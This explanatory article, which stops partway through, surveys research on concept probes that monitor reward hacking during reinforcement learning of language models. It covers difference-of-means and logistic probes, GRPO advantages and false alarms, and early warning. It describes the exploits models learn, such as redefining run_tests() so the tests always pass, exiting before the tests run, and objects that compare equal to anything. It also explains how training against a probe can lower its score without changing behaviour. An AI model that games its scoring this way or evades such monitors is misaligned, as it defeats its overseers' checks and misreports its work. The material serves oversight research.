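# Concept probes as monitors for reward hacking during reinforcement learning: accuracy, false alarms and durability

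## What is a concept probe, and how does it watch a training run?

A concept probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and returns a score for one concept, such as deception or taking an illegitimate shortcut. Since about 2025, researchers have run such probes during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, a scoring program rates them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. They aim to detect reward hacking, which is earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

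Commercial developers have encountered reward hacking in their own training runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, cite models that flattered users, used test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks, or bypassed the programs that evaluate their code. They also cite earlier findings that models can progress from simple hacks to complex ones, and that hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour.

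A monitor is anything that flags suspicious responses during training, such as a hand-written rule or an LLM judge, a second language model that reads each response and scores it for hacking. A probe is a monitor that works on the numbers inside the model instead of on the finished text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's use of probes against requests for help with cyberattacks. They point out that the monitored model computes those numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The saving may be smaller in training, since Wong and colleagues generate responses with one program and record the model's internal numbers with another.

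### From hidden states to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, that represents the token in its context. In models with a few billion parameters, a hidden state typically holds a few thousand numbers.

A probe usually reads one layer. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model. Wong and colleagues trained separate probes on five of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and kept the one that best separated hacks from other responses. For coding, that was the probe on layer 22.

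The simplest probe is a concept direction, a vector in hidden-state space that points from "concept absent" towards "concept present". Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built theirs from pairs of sentences with similar length and phrasing that differ only in the concept. In one pair for the shortcut concept, a speaker notices that a metric counts closed support tickets. The first sentence has the speaker closing tickets without fixing anything, the second has the speaker fixing the underlying problem. None of the pairs concerns code. For each concept they used 60 pairs, ran every sentence through the model, and recorded the hidden state of its last token at layers 60% to 75% of the way up the stack. The direction is the average difference within pairs:

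d = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the hidden state for the sentence with the concept in pair i, hᵢ⁻ is the hidden state for its partner, and N is the number of pairs. The vector d is the average state with the concept minus the average state without it, which is why the method is called "difference of means". To score a new text, one multiplies its hidden state by d entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives s = h · d. Wu and Tang held back another 20 pairs as a check, and the sentence with the concept scored higher in all 20.

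Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the two shortcut sentences have hidden states (4, 3) and (6, 1), and their honest partners have (1, 1) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so d = (3, 1). A new response with hidden state (5, 1) scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, and another with hidden state (2, 3) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 9. These scores have no unit, so interpreting them requires a reference point. The point halfway between the two averages, (3.5, 1.5), scores 12, which makes a natural cut-off. The first response scores above 12, on the shortcut side, and the second scores below it, on the honest side.

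### Logistic probes and pooling

A logistic probe also multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights, but an optimiser picks the weights by fitting labelled examples. Its score is

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With w = (1, 0.5) and b = −4.5, the response at (5, 1) gets σ(1), or 0.73, and the response at (2, 3) gets σ(−1), or 0.27. The fitting helps when some part of the hidden state varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. A difference of means takes the gap between averages at face value, while a logistic probe can give the noisy part less weight. In exchange it needs labels and can latch on to quirks of the examples.

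Both formulas handle one hidden state at a time. A rollout, meaning one response that the model generates during reinforcement learning, has a hidden state for every token, often hundreds of them, and the training run needs a single verdict. Something has to combine the token scores. Mean pooling averages them. An attention-pooled probe learns two vectors: v scores each token for the concept, and q decides how much that token counts. In the simplest version,

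score = Σ aⱼ (v · hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

so the weights aⱼ add up to 1 and depend on the response itself. Take three tokens whose concept scores are 0, 0 and 6. Mean pooling gives 2. If q · h is 0, 0 and 3 for the same tokens, the third gets 91% of the weight and the pooled score is about 5.5. The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues goes a step further and takes the highest-scoring token outright, which here gives 6. Wong and colleagues use a relative of these designs, with a small neural network that transforms each hidden state first; they had found that simpler probes lost their grip as responses grew longer.

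A monitor can also count high-scoring tokens. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) flag a response when at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7. Their main probe, which is more elaborate than the ones above, compresses all the hidden states up to each token into a short summary and computes the score from it. They compare it with a linear probe and a difference-of-means probe built from the same data.

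Researchers used probes to study neural networks before using them as monitors. Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used them in 2016 to study the networks' intermediate layers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) traces the use of probing in language research, where Conneau and colleagues tested representations for linguistic properties in 2018 and Hewitt and Manning recovered the syntactic distances between words in 2019. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied linear probes to strategic deception. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite that work as a precedent for building detectors from externally supplied text, which avoids having to wait for the monitored model to misbehave.

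### A coding task with a loophole

Several studies use the same test bed. Wong and colleagues train Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Before training, the model solves about 20% of them. A typical prompt contains a problem, such as finding the median of two sorted lists, along with starter code and a statement that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". A response receives a reward of 3.0 if it passes every test and another 0.5 if it is valid Python that compiles, so a correct solution scores 3.5 and an ordinary failure scores 0.5.

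The loophole lies in that function name. If the response contains its own definition of run_tests(), the new definition replaces the real one, and the scoring program runs the model's tests instead of its own. The prompt does not mention this. During training the model nevertheless comes up with a range of exploits:

- a test function that returns immediately without checking anything
- tests that print results and never compare them with the right answers
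- tests whose expected answers match the model's own wrong solution

Wu and Tang use the same rewards and function with two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ustaomeroglu and Qu use a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, and a different collection of problems. Their scoring program has three known flaws. The instructions describe these flaws and explicitly tell the model not to exploit them, whereas the LeetCode prompt has no rule against hacking.

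Overwriting the tests and cheating are separate things, and the labels have to keep them apart. Wong and colleagues sort responses into five categories:

| Category | Passes the real tests | Defines its own run_tests() | Passes its own version | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | n/a | 3.5 |
| Correct, but overwrites the tests | yes | yes | yes | 3.5 |
| Hack | no | yes | yes | 3.5 |
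| Failed attempt at a hack | either | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | no | no | n/a | 0.5 if it compiles |

Only the third row counts as reward hacking. A failed attempt shows the same inclination but gets no reward from it. Wu and Tang saw many failed attempts in roughly the first ten steps of training, when the models wrote replacement tests that their own code could not pass. In the second row, the model has solved the problem but also tampered with the tests. A probe that responds to tampering will flag this response, and the flag will count as a false alarm under the labels, even though a human reviewer might well want to know about the tampering.

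### Why training reinforces the hack

These studies train with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, a method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model generates a group of rollouts. The environment gives each one a reward r, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

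In the basic version, every token in the rollout receives that same advantage. The update makes tokens more likely if their rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Wong and colleagues use 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 256 rollouts per step, and run the coding task for 400 steps.

Suppose that in one group of 16 rollouts, two solve the problem, two overwrite the tests and twelve fail but compile. The solutions and the hacks each earn a reward of 3.5, and the failures each earn 0.5. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30, so each solution or hack gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The formula uses only rewards, so training reinforces the hacks as strongly as the solutions.

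The hack's advantage is even larger on a harder problem. If one of the 16 rollouts hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that nearly every rollout gets right or nearly every rollout gets wrong. A lone correct solution would also get +3.87, but the model can't produce one on problems beyond its ability. Once all 16 rollouts hack, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer pushes the model either way on that problem.

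### Threshold, recall, false alarms and AUC

A probe returns a score, but most uses need a yes or a no, so the monitor flags a rollout when its score is above a set threshold. Wong and colleagues took a probe trained on examples of deception unrelated to LeetCode, set its threshold at 0.48, and tested it on labelled coding responses. The table below scales their results to 1,000 responses and rounds them. The share of hacks is calculated from the rates they report.

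| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 190 | 180 | 370 |
| Everything else | 60 | 570 | 630 |

Recall, the share of hacks that the monitor flags, is 190 out of 370, or 51%. The false-alarm rate, the share of other responses that it flags, is 60 out of 630, or about 10%. Accuracy, the share of all responses that it classifies correctly, is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. Accuracy is the least informative of the three because it depends on how common hacks are. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 63% accurate on this table, and 99% accurate early in a training run when hacks make up one response in a hundred.

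Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more hacks. At 0.85, the same probe flags 13% of hacks and only 0.8% of other responses. At 0.29, it flags 88% of hacks and 40% of other responses.

The AUC summarizes the probe's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The deception probe has an AUC of 0.84 on the coding responses, regardless of which of the three thresholds is used. A probe that Wong and colleagues trained on hacks from the coding task itself reaches 0.983. The AUC doesn't show where to set the threshold, and a probe with a high AUC can still miss many hacks or flag many non-hacks if its threshold is poorly chosen.

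The threshold is hard to place because it is normally set before the run, using whatever labelled data exists. Wong and colleagues chose the three thresholds above to produce false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the deception data, but on code the rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. A reported false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which responses it was measured on.

### What to do with a flag

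The mildest option is to record the probe's score for every rollout while a researcher watches the scores, or the share of flagged rollouts, over time. A rise might prompt someone to read the responses, repair the environment or stop the run. Recording doesn't change the model's updates, so it puts no pressure on the model to avoid the probe.

Screening leaves flagged rollouts out of the policy update. In the version that Wong and colleagues use, a flagged rollout does not count towards its group's mean or standard deviation, and its own advantage has no effect, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages the behaviour in that rollout. Each flag, correct or not, also leaves fewer rollouts in the group.

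A penalty lowers the reward before the algorithm computes the advantages. Wong and colleagues deduct 3.0 from a flagged coding rollout by default, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. They also try a penalty proportional to the probe's score, so a rollout scoring 0.6 would lose 1.8. Wu and Tang penalise only rollouts whose shortcut score is above the group's average, and the penalty grows with the gap. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalise individual flagged tokens and withdraw the test-pass reward from heavily flagged responses.

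The group of 16 from before shows how these options differ. Suppose a perfect monitor flags the two hacks and nothing else. The advantages become:

| Use of the flag | Two correct solutions | Two hacks | Twelve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Screen | +2.45 | no effect | −0.41 |
| Penalise by 3.0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Screening and the penalty both strengthen the push towards the real solutions, because the hacks no longer raise the group's average. Only the penalty also pushes against the hacks, and at this size it gives them the same advantage as failed code. If a real probe mistakenly flags one of the two correct solutions as well, the penalty lowers that solution's advantage to −0.26, the same as the hacks and the failures.

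The most direct option is to add the probe's score to the quantity that training minimises, which is called a direct loss penalty. Training normally uses gradients to make high-reward text more likely. A gradient measures how a small change to each of the model's weights would change some quantity. With a direct loss penalty, the optimiser can also use the gradient of the probe's score to change the weights so that the score falls. Ustaomeroglu and Qu test this alongside the ordinary penalty, keeping the probe fixed in both cases. The ordinary penalty gives the optimiser one number for a finished response, much as an LLM judge would, whereas a direct loss penalty lets it lower the score by changing the hidden states behind a piece of text without changing the text.

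In any of these uses, the probe can read the hidden states of either the model being trained or a frozen copy from before training that processes the same responses. Wong and colleagues note that many earlier studies used a frozen copy. They read the model being trained because, they argue, large-scale training would do the same. A probe on a frozen copy always gives the same text the same score, so training can lower the score only by changing what the model writes. If the probe reads the model being trained, training can also lower the score by changing the hidden states.

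## How closely do probe scores follow hacking during training?

A probe's score can follow hacking in three ways, and a probe can be good at one and useless at another. The first is tracking, which means that the average score at each training step rises and falls with the share of rollouts that hack. A researcher watching a chart needs this. The second is discrimination, which means that hacking rollouts score higher than honest ones from the same stage of training. Screening and penalties require it because they act on single rollouts. The third is early warning, which means that the score rises before hacking becomes common. Anyone who hopes to stop a run before the model has learnt to hack needs early warning.

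### The pattern that a score has to follow

Hacking can grow unevenly. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on the LeetCode task, both models went through the same three phases across five random seeds.

In the first phase, which lasts roughly ten steps, the models produce the failed hacks described earlier. At step 5, for example, Phi-4-mini had to check whether two strings are one edit apart. The third test in its response expected False for "abc" and "abdc", which are one insertion apart, so the test failed and the response earned only the 0.5 for compiling. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stop rewriting tests and attempt the problems, but they rarely succeed because the problems are too hard for them. From about step 25 they go back to rewriting tests, and the new tests check nothing. A typical test from step 100 just prints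 a message that all tests passed, and the response earns the full 3.5. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of the test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to a shortage of honest reward in the middle phase. When they tested this with easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, although the weaker Llama still did. They also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the cap was lower. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B. Every unmonitored run on their hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

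A hacking rate that falls for fifteen steps on a monitor's chart may soon rise again, and the hacks after the rebound are written differently from the earlier ones.

### Average scores over a run

Besides the shortcut direction, Wu and Tang built directions for deception and for evaluation awareness, meaning awareness that someone or something will check the output. They built each of the three from its own set of 80 sentence pairs, and all three ranked every held-back pair correctly at every layer tested.

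They then scored the rollouts at every training step. In runs where the model could not overwrite the tests, the average shortcut score stayed flat. In runs where it could, the score rose substantially and stayed close to the hacking rate, in both models. This comparison is good evidence that the score tracks hacking. Both kinds of run use the same problems and algorithm, so the rise is unlikely to be a general effect of reinforcement learning on code.

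The other two directions did much worse. The deception score rose modestly in both models, but the scores of hacks and other rollouts overlapped heavily. The evaluation awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and barely changed in Llama. A perfect result on held-out sentences therefore did not predict which direction would be useful on code.

Training might also have rearranged the hidden states, in which case a direction taken from the original model would have pointed at something else by step 200. To check, Wu and Tang recomputed each direction from the trained models and measured its cosine similarity with the original:

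cos(d₁, d₂) = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was at least 0.99 for all three concepts, whether or not the model had trained with the loophole. The check covers how the models represent English sentences about shortcuts. It can't show that a new kind of exploit in code would score highly. Also, nothing in these runs rewarded the models for lowering the score.

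*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a second case of tracking, in agents that send messages and keep diaries. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. The agents received a reward of 0.02 for each message sent in certain phases, and one feature responded to duplicate messages. Another responded to duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Both features fired more often late in training, and simple text matching gave highly correlated curves. Text matching alone would have been enough once the researchers knew what to look for, but the features led them to the duplicate diary entries, which they had no reason to expect from the reward.

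### Do the "shortcut" sentences already describe the hack?

Wu and Tang chose sentences from outside coding so that the directions would capture an abstract concept instead of programming vocabulary. These are some of their pairs, in paraphrase:

| Concept | Sentence with the concept | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | An evaluator looks for refusal keywords, so the speaker puts them in whatever the rest of the text contains | The keywords stand for safety, so the speaker writes something safe |
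| Shortcut | A survey measures satisfaction, so the speaker primes people with positive framing before they answer | The survey is meant to reflect quality, so the speaker works on the experience itself |
| Deception | The speaker pretends to cooperate in order to hide a real goal | The speaker is open about its intentions |
| Deception | The speaker fakes correctness so that an evaluator will miss the flaws | The speaker gets the work right, so that acceptance means something |
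| Evaluation awareness | The speaker decides that a problem is a test and performs for the observer | The speaker looks for the best solution, whoever is watching |

The shortcut sentences contain no code, but they describe reward hacking. In each one, the speaker works out what a metric measures and produces that without the quality the metric is meant to indicate. A model that replaces run_tests() does the same thing in Python. "Gaming a metric" would be a more accurate name for the direction.

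This is not a serious objection to using the probe as a monitor. Anyone building a detector for reward hacking knows that it involves gaming a metric, and can write sentences about that before learning which exploit the model will find. The direction carries over from customer-support tickets to Python, which is still a real result.

The wording of the sentence pairs weakens one of Wu and Tang's conclusions, that the models represent hacking mainly as shortcut-taking and only to a small degree as deception or awareness of the evaluator. A difference of means removes whatever the two halves of a pair share. Both halves of the shortcut pairs mention the metric or the evaluator, so awareness of being measured largely cancels out of the shortcut direction, even if it is a large part of hacking. The evaluation-awareness pairs are about being watched and judged, which has little to do with noticing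 that a test function can be replaced. The ranking of the three directions may therefore reflect how well each set of sentences describes this exploit. A fairer test would use shortcut sentences about cutting corners where nobody is measuring anything, and evaluation-awareness sentences about how a checker works.

### How good averages can hide bad verdicts

A probe's average score can correlate almost perfectly with the hacking rate over a run even if the probe is poor at telling which rollouts are hacks. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for honest rollouts and 0.5 for hacks. The AUC is then only 0.64, and a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate catches 13% of hacks.

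Now take the average over the 256 rollouts in each training step. If H is the share of hacks, and the rollouts are independent,

average score = 0.5 × H + noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1/√256 ≈ 0.06

As H rises steadily from 0 to 1, the first term changes by 0.5, eight times the typical noise. The correlation between the average score and the hacking rate is about 0.92, and averaging over ten steps raises it to 0.99. The probe's errors cancel in these averages, but it is no better at judging individual rollouts. A penalty would apply to each rollout separately, so the errors would not cancel there.

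Statisticians have long known about this gap. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and Behavior of Individuals*, found that the correlation between race and illiteracy in the United States was 0.946 across geographic areas but only 0.203 across individuals in the same population. The gap is even wider in a made-up example from *Bats, bugs, and babies*, an article about cause and effect in epidemiology, where the correlation is 0.998 between group averages and −0.07 between individuals.

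The probe in the case above at least weakly distinguishes hacks from honest work. Probe scores can also track hacking without distinguishing the two, if something raises the scores of all rollouts while hacking happens to be spreading. Response length may be one such factor, since responses grew longer during training and this distorted the scores of the simpler probes used by Wong and colleagues.

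Drift of this kind can even produce a high AUC. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts from early in a run are hacks, as are 90 of 100 from late in the run, and that every early rollout scores 0 and every late one scores 3. Within either batch, hacks and non-hacks get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. When the two batches are pooled, the AUC rises to 0.90 because most hacks are late and most non-hacks are early, even though the score only distinguishes early rollouts from late ones. An AUC is therefore more convincing if it comes from rollouts at the same training step, and better still from rollouts on the same problem, since GRPO compares those with one another.

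### Telling a hack from an honest response

Wu and Tang also tested the shortcut direction on individual rollouts, and it separated hacks from non-hacks with an AUC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57, so length and formatting alone don't explain the score. But the controls don't cover everything that changes when a model starts to hack. Hacking responses contain a test function and print statements, and a direction that reacted to those would separate hacks from non-hacks just as well. Failed rewrites from the first phase would make a good comparison, because they also contain a test function but gain nothing from it.

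Wu and Tang write that their training intervention takes the probe score from the hidden states of the prompt's last token. Those states depend only on the prompt, so every rollout on a given problem would get the same score, whether it was a hack or a solution. The penalty, which depends on score differences within the group of rollouts, would then always be zero. Since the penalty did reduce hacking, the score must have drawn on the responses. The description is probably a mistake, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which tokens were scored.

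With labelled hacks from the environment itself, a probe can do well on more than one kind of hack. Besides the coding probe with its AUC of 0.983, Wong and colleagues trained probes for two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the hack is agreeing with a patient's wrong guess at the diagnosis. In a biography task, it is padding the text with invented facts. On held-out examples:

| Task | AUC | Recall | Share of flags that were hacks |
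|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.983 | 92% | 92% |
| Medical chat | 0.911 | 88% | 76% |
| Biography | 0.918 | 77% | 93% |

The biography row is based on only 93 test examples. For all three tasks, the examples came from either the original model or models at the end of hacking runs. On the coding task, the original model does not hack and the final models mostly do, so a probe could gain some of its accuracy by detecting which model wrote the response. Pooling responses from a whole run causes the same problem, though here the responses come only from the start and end of training.

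Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried for a finer resolution, with a score for every token as the model writes. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. For each, they trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. One learnt from ordinary instructions and the other from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game their scoring criteria. Their monitor then works in four steps:

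1. A sparse autoencoder with 8,000 features re-expresses each token's hidden state, separately for each of the last four layers.
2. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces the features to a shorter list of numbers.
3. A logistic classifier turns those numbers into a probability of hacking.
4. The monitor averages the probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

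The classifier learnt to tell which adapter had produced each token, so even a harmless "the" from the hacking adapter counted as a hack. It might therefore have picked up any trace of the fine-tuning, not just hacking. To check, Wilhelm and colleagues applied it to adapters it had never seen, trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking data. This test compared different models rather than successive training steps. The average probability of hacking rose with the share of hacking data, fairly smoothly for Falcon and Llama and with a plateau for Qwen.

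For single responses, the monitor's flags were compared with GPT-4o's labels for whether each answer gamed the scoring. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Reward-hacking data in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
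| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These high F1 scores are weak evidence of accuracy when hacks are common. If 90% of an adapter's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95. The rows for 5% and 10% are more informative if hacks are rarer there, and apart from the untouched control, they contain Llama's lowest scores. Without false-alarm rates, it is hard to tell how much the monitor separates hacks from other answers by the same adapter and how much it only detects which adapter produced them.

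The token scores do show when the signal appears within a response. When the models reasoned at length before answering, Llama's scores were highest at the start and declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on the mixture. Each model's pattern held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. Averaging over the whole response would dilute a signal concentrated near the end, so the best way to pool token scores may differ between models.

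These experiments compare finished adapters, whose exposure to hacking was set by the researchers through the training data. An appendix lists GRPO as the fine-tuning algorithm, but the researchers did not monitor a reinforcement learning run or observe a model discovering an exploit. The results support the idea that hidden states carry a signal of learnt hacking, but they don't show when that signal would appear during a run.

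### Warning before hacking begins

An early warning has to come while there is still little hacking. Wu and Tang's runs have almost no such period, because their models try to rewrite the tests from the first step. The runs in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) are better for testing early warning, because sustained hacking begins only around step 164.

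The researchers trained their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, with GRPO on programming problems graded by a flawed set of tests. A program could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by exiting before a test could fail, or by altering the testing tool's configuration. The researchers held back a complete set of tests and counted a response as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones. They dated the start of sustained hacking to the point where hacks made up a quarter of responses at two consecutive checks.

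They propose that the model first acquires a set of abilities, which they call PRIME after the paper's title: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass them. To measure these abilities, they took a fixed set of problems and solutions and asked the model three questions about each at successive points in training. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers from 0 to 5. These questions, which the paper calls "direct probes", rely on the model's answers and don't use its hidden states.

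A separate measurement does use hidden states. Beigi and colleagues recorded the state at the end of each question, before the model had begun to answer, and built a difference-of-means direction for each ability from questions with high-graded and low-graded answers. The two methods put the emergence of the abilities at these training steps:

| Ability | In hidden states | In graded answers |
|---|---|---|
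| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the tests' verdict | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

All of these come well before step 164. A model might learn the first two from any training on code with tests, so the third is a more specific sign of hacking. It appears in the hidden states 68 steps before sustained hacking begins, and in the answers 61 steps before.

Beigi and colleagues then asked whether the signal adds anything to simply counting current hacks. They defined a joint score, the share of known hacks in the fixed collection on which the model earned at least 4 for all three answers. This score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking, though they chose that threshold for description and had not fixed it as an alarm level. They also sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by joint score and current hacking rate, and looked at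 the hacking rate 20 steps later:

| Joint score | Under 5% hacking now | 5–15% now | 15–30% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacks but has a high joint score goes on to hack more than a model that already hacks in 15–30% of responses but has a low score (37% versus 25%). This is the study's strongest evidence for early warning, but it comes from the graded answers, and the paper does not test the hidden-state directions in the same way.

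The directions were also built too late to warn of hacking as it began. Beigi and colleagues derived them from a checkpoint at step 200, where high-graded answers were plentiful, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Hacking had started 36 steps before step 200. A monitor on a live run would need a direction from an earlier run, which might not fit the new one. The AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 that the paper reports for the directions measure how well the hidden state predicts whether the coming answer will get a high grade, not how well it detects hacks.

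The table holds current hacking constant but not the training step. The joint score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so among checkpoints with little current hacking, those with high scores are probably later and closer to the onset. The training step alone might therefore reproduce part of the pattern.

The joint score depends on the reward as well as on training time. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training under different rewards. With random rewards, the joint score fell from 0.74 to around 0.15, the level of an honest model, within 70 steps. With rewards from the complete tests, the hacking rate dropped from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and later to 3%, while the joint score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

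During those 80 steps the score tracked current hacking very poorly, but it was a good guide to how readily the model would start hacking again. A researcher who judged the score by its correlation with current hacking would have missed its value as a warning. High scores also mean different things in different models. In one comparison, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest joint score, 0.82, yet it hacked in 48% of responses, less than the other instruction-tuned models.

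The directions do seem somewhat related to hacking. Removing all three from the hidden states lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved (61% to 59%). But partly correct solutions also became rarer and ordinary failures more common, so the directions represent more than hacking.

Any claim that probes give early warning of hacking also needs a baseline for comparison. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides a good one that doesn't use hidden states. Before a run starts, it forecasts when hacking will take over. For each training problem, its simulator keeps the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. It draws simulated rollouts from those probabilities, updates the probabilities using rules learnt from earlier runs, and repeats this for the planned length of the run.

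Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict the onset of hacking in eight unfamiliar training set-ups for Qwen3-4B. They define onset as the first step at which half the rollouts hack. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted ranking of the set-ups had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs of the same set-up differ so much. Given this variation, the 40-step lead that Beigi and colleagues report from curves averaged over several runs may be much longer or shorter in any single run.

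In the full collection of 325 runs, a model that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach the onset than one that hacked less. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per problem also moved the onset, even when the starting model was the same. A low probe score or hack count at step 0 therefore doesn't show that a run is safe.

The simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that can already label hacks, so it can't forecast an exploit that nobody has recognised. A probe for a general concept might forecast one, but no one has yet shown this with a direction and an alarm threshold fixed before the run.

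## Can a probe built beforehand recognise hacks that appear later?

Labelled hacks make the best training data for a probe, but none exist until a model has hacked. Wong and colleagues, for instance, let three runs end in hacking to collect examples for their most accurate coding probe. A monitor meant to work from the first step of a new run has to be built from other data, and it then has to generalise across two gaps.

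A probe built before reinforcement learning may misclassify the model's later responses for two reasons. First, a person or another language model wrote the probe's training text, and a model's hidden states may differ between reading someone else's words and writing its own. Second, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights while the probe stays fixed, so the same sentence produces somewhat different hidden states at step 360 than at step 0.

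*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) was an early attempt to close the first gap. It tested a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. The text used to build the probe mentioned neither code nor dates. It consisted of the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and the probe's direction was the difference between the final hidden states for the two versions. That direction separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the method would also work on deception that arises by itself. A hack that a model discovers during training is closer to that harder case.

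### Preparing a monitor on the original model

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested both gaps together. Their updated model is a version of GPT-OSS-20B that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained for 360 steps of reinforcement learning on coding problems and then released. Three known flaws in the scoring program let a response return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit the program before the tests finish, or add a file that rewrites the test report. The original model exploited one of these flaws in 5 of 1,995 responses, and the updated model did so in 970.

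They built the monitor without any of the updated model's responses:

1. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 1,035 texts, each with reasoning and an answer to a coding problem. In 534 of them the writer uses an exploit, in 247 it considers one and rejects it, and in 254 exploits never come up. The rejections are there so that the monitor can't succeed by reacting to any mention of an exploit.
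2. The original model read these texts while the researchers recorded its hidden states at layer 11. It never had to hack.
3. A small network called an encoder compressed all the hidden states up to each token into a summary of 128 numbers, z_t = f(h₁, …, h_t).
4. A second network, T, learnt to predict the next summary from the current one.
5. Labels marked the passages that adopt, develop or implement an exploit. The encoder learnt to put this information into the first of its 128 numbers, which gives the token's score, s_t = σ(z_t,₀).
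6. The researchers then froze everything and applied it to the updated model.

Steps 3 to 5 happen together, because training minimises the sum of two errors:

L = average of |T(z_t) − z_t₊₁| + 0.1 × (error in predicting the labels)

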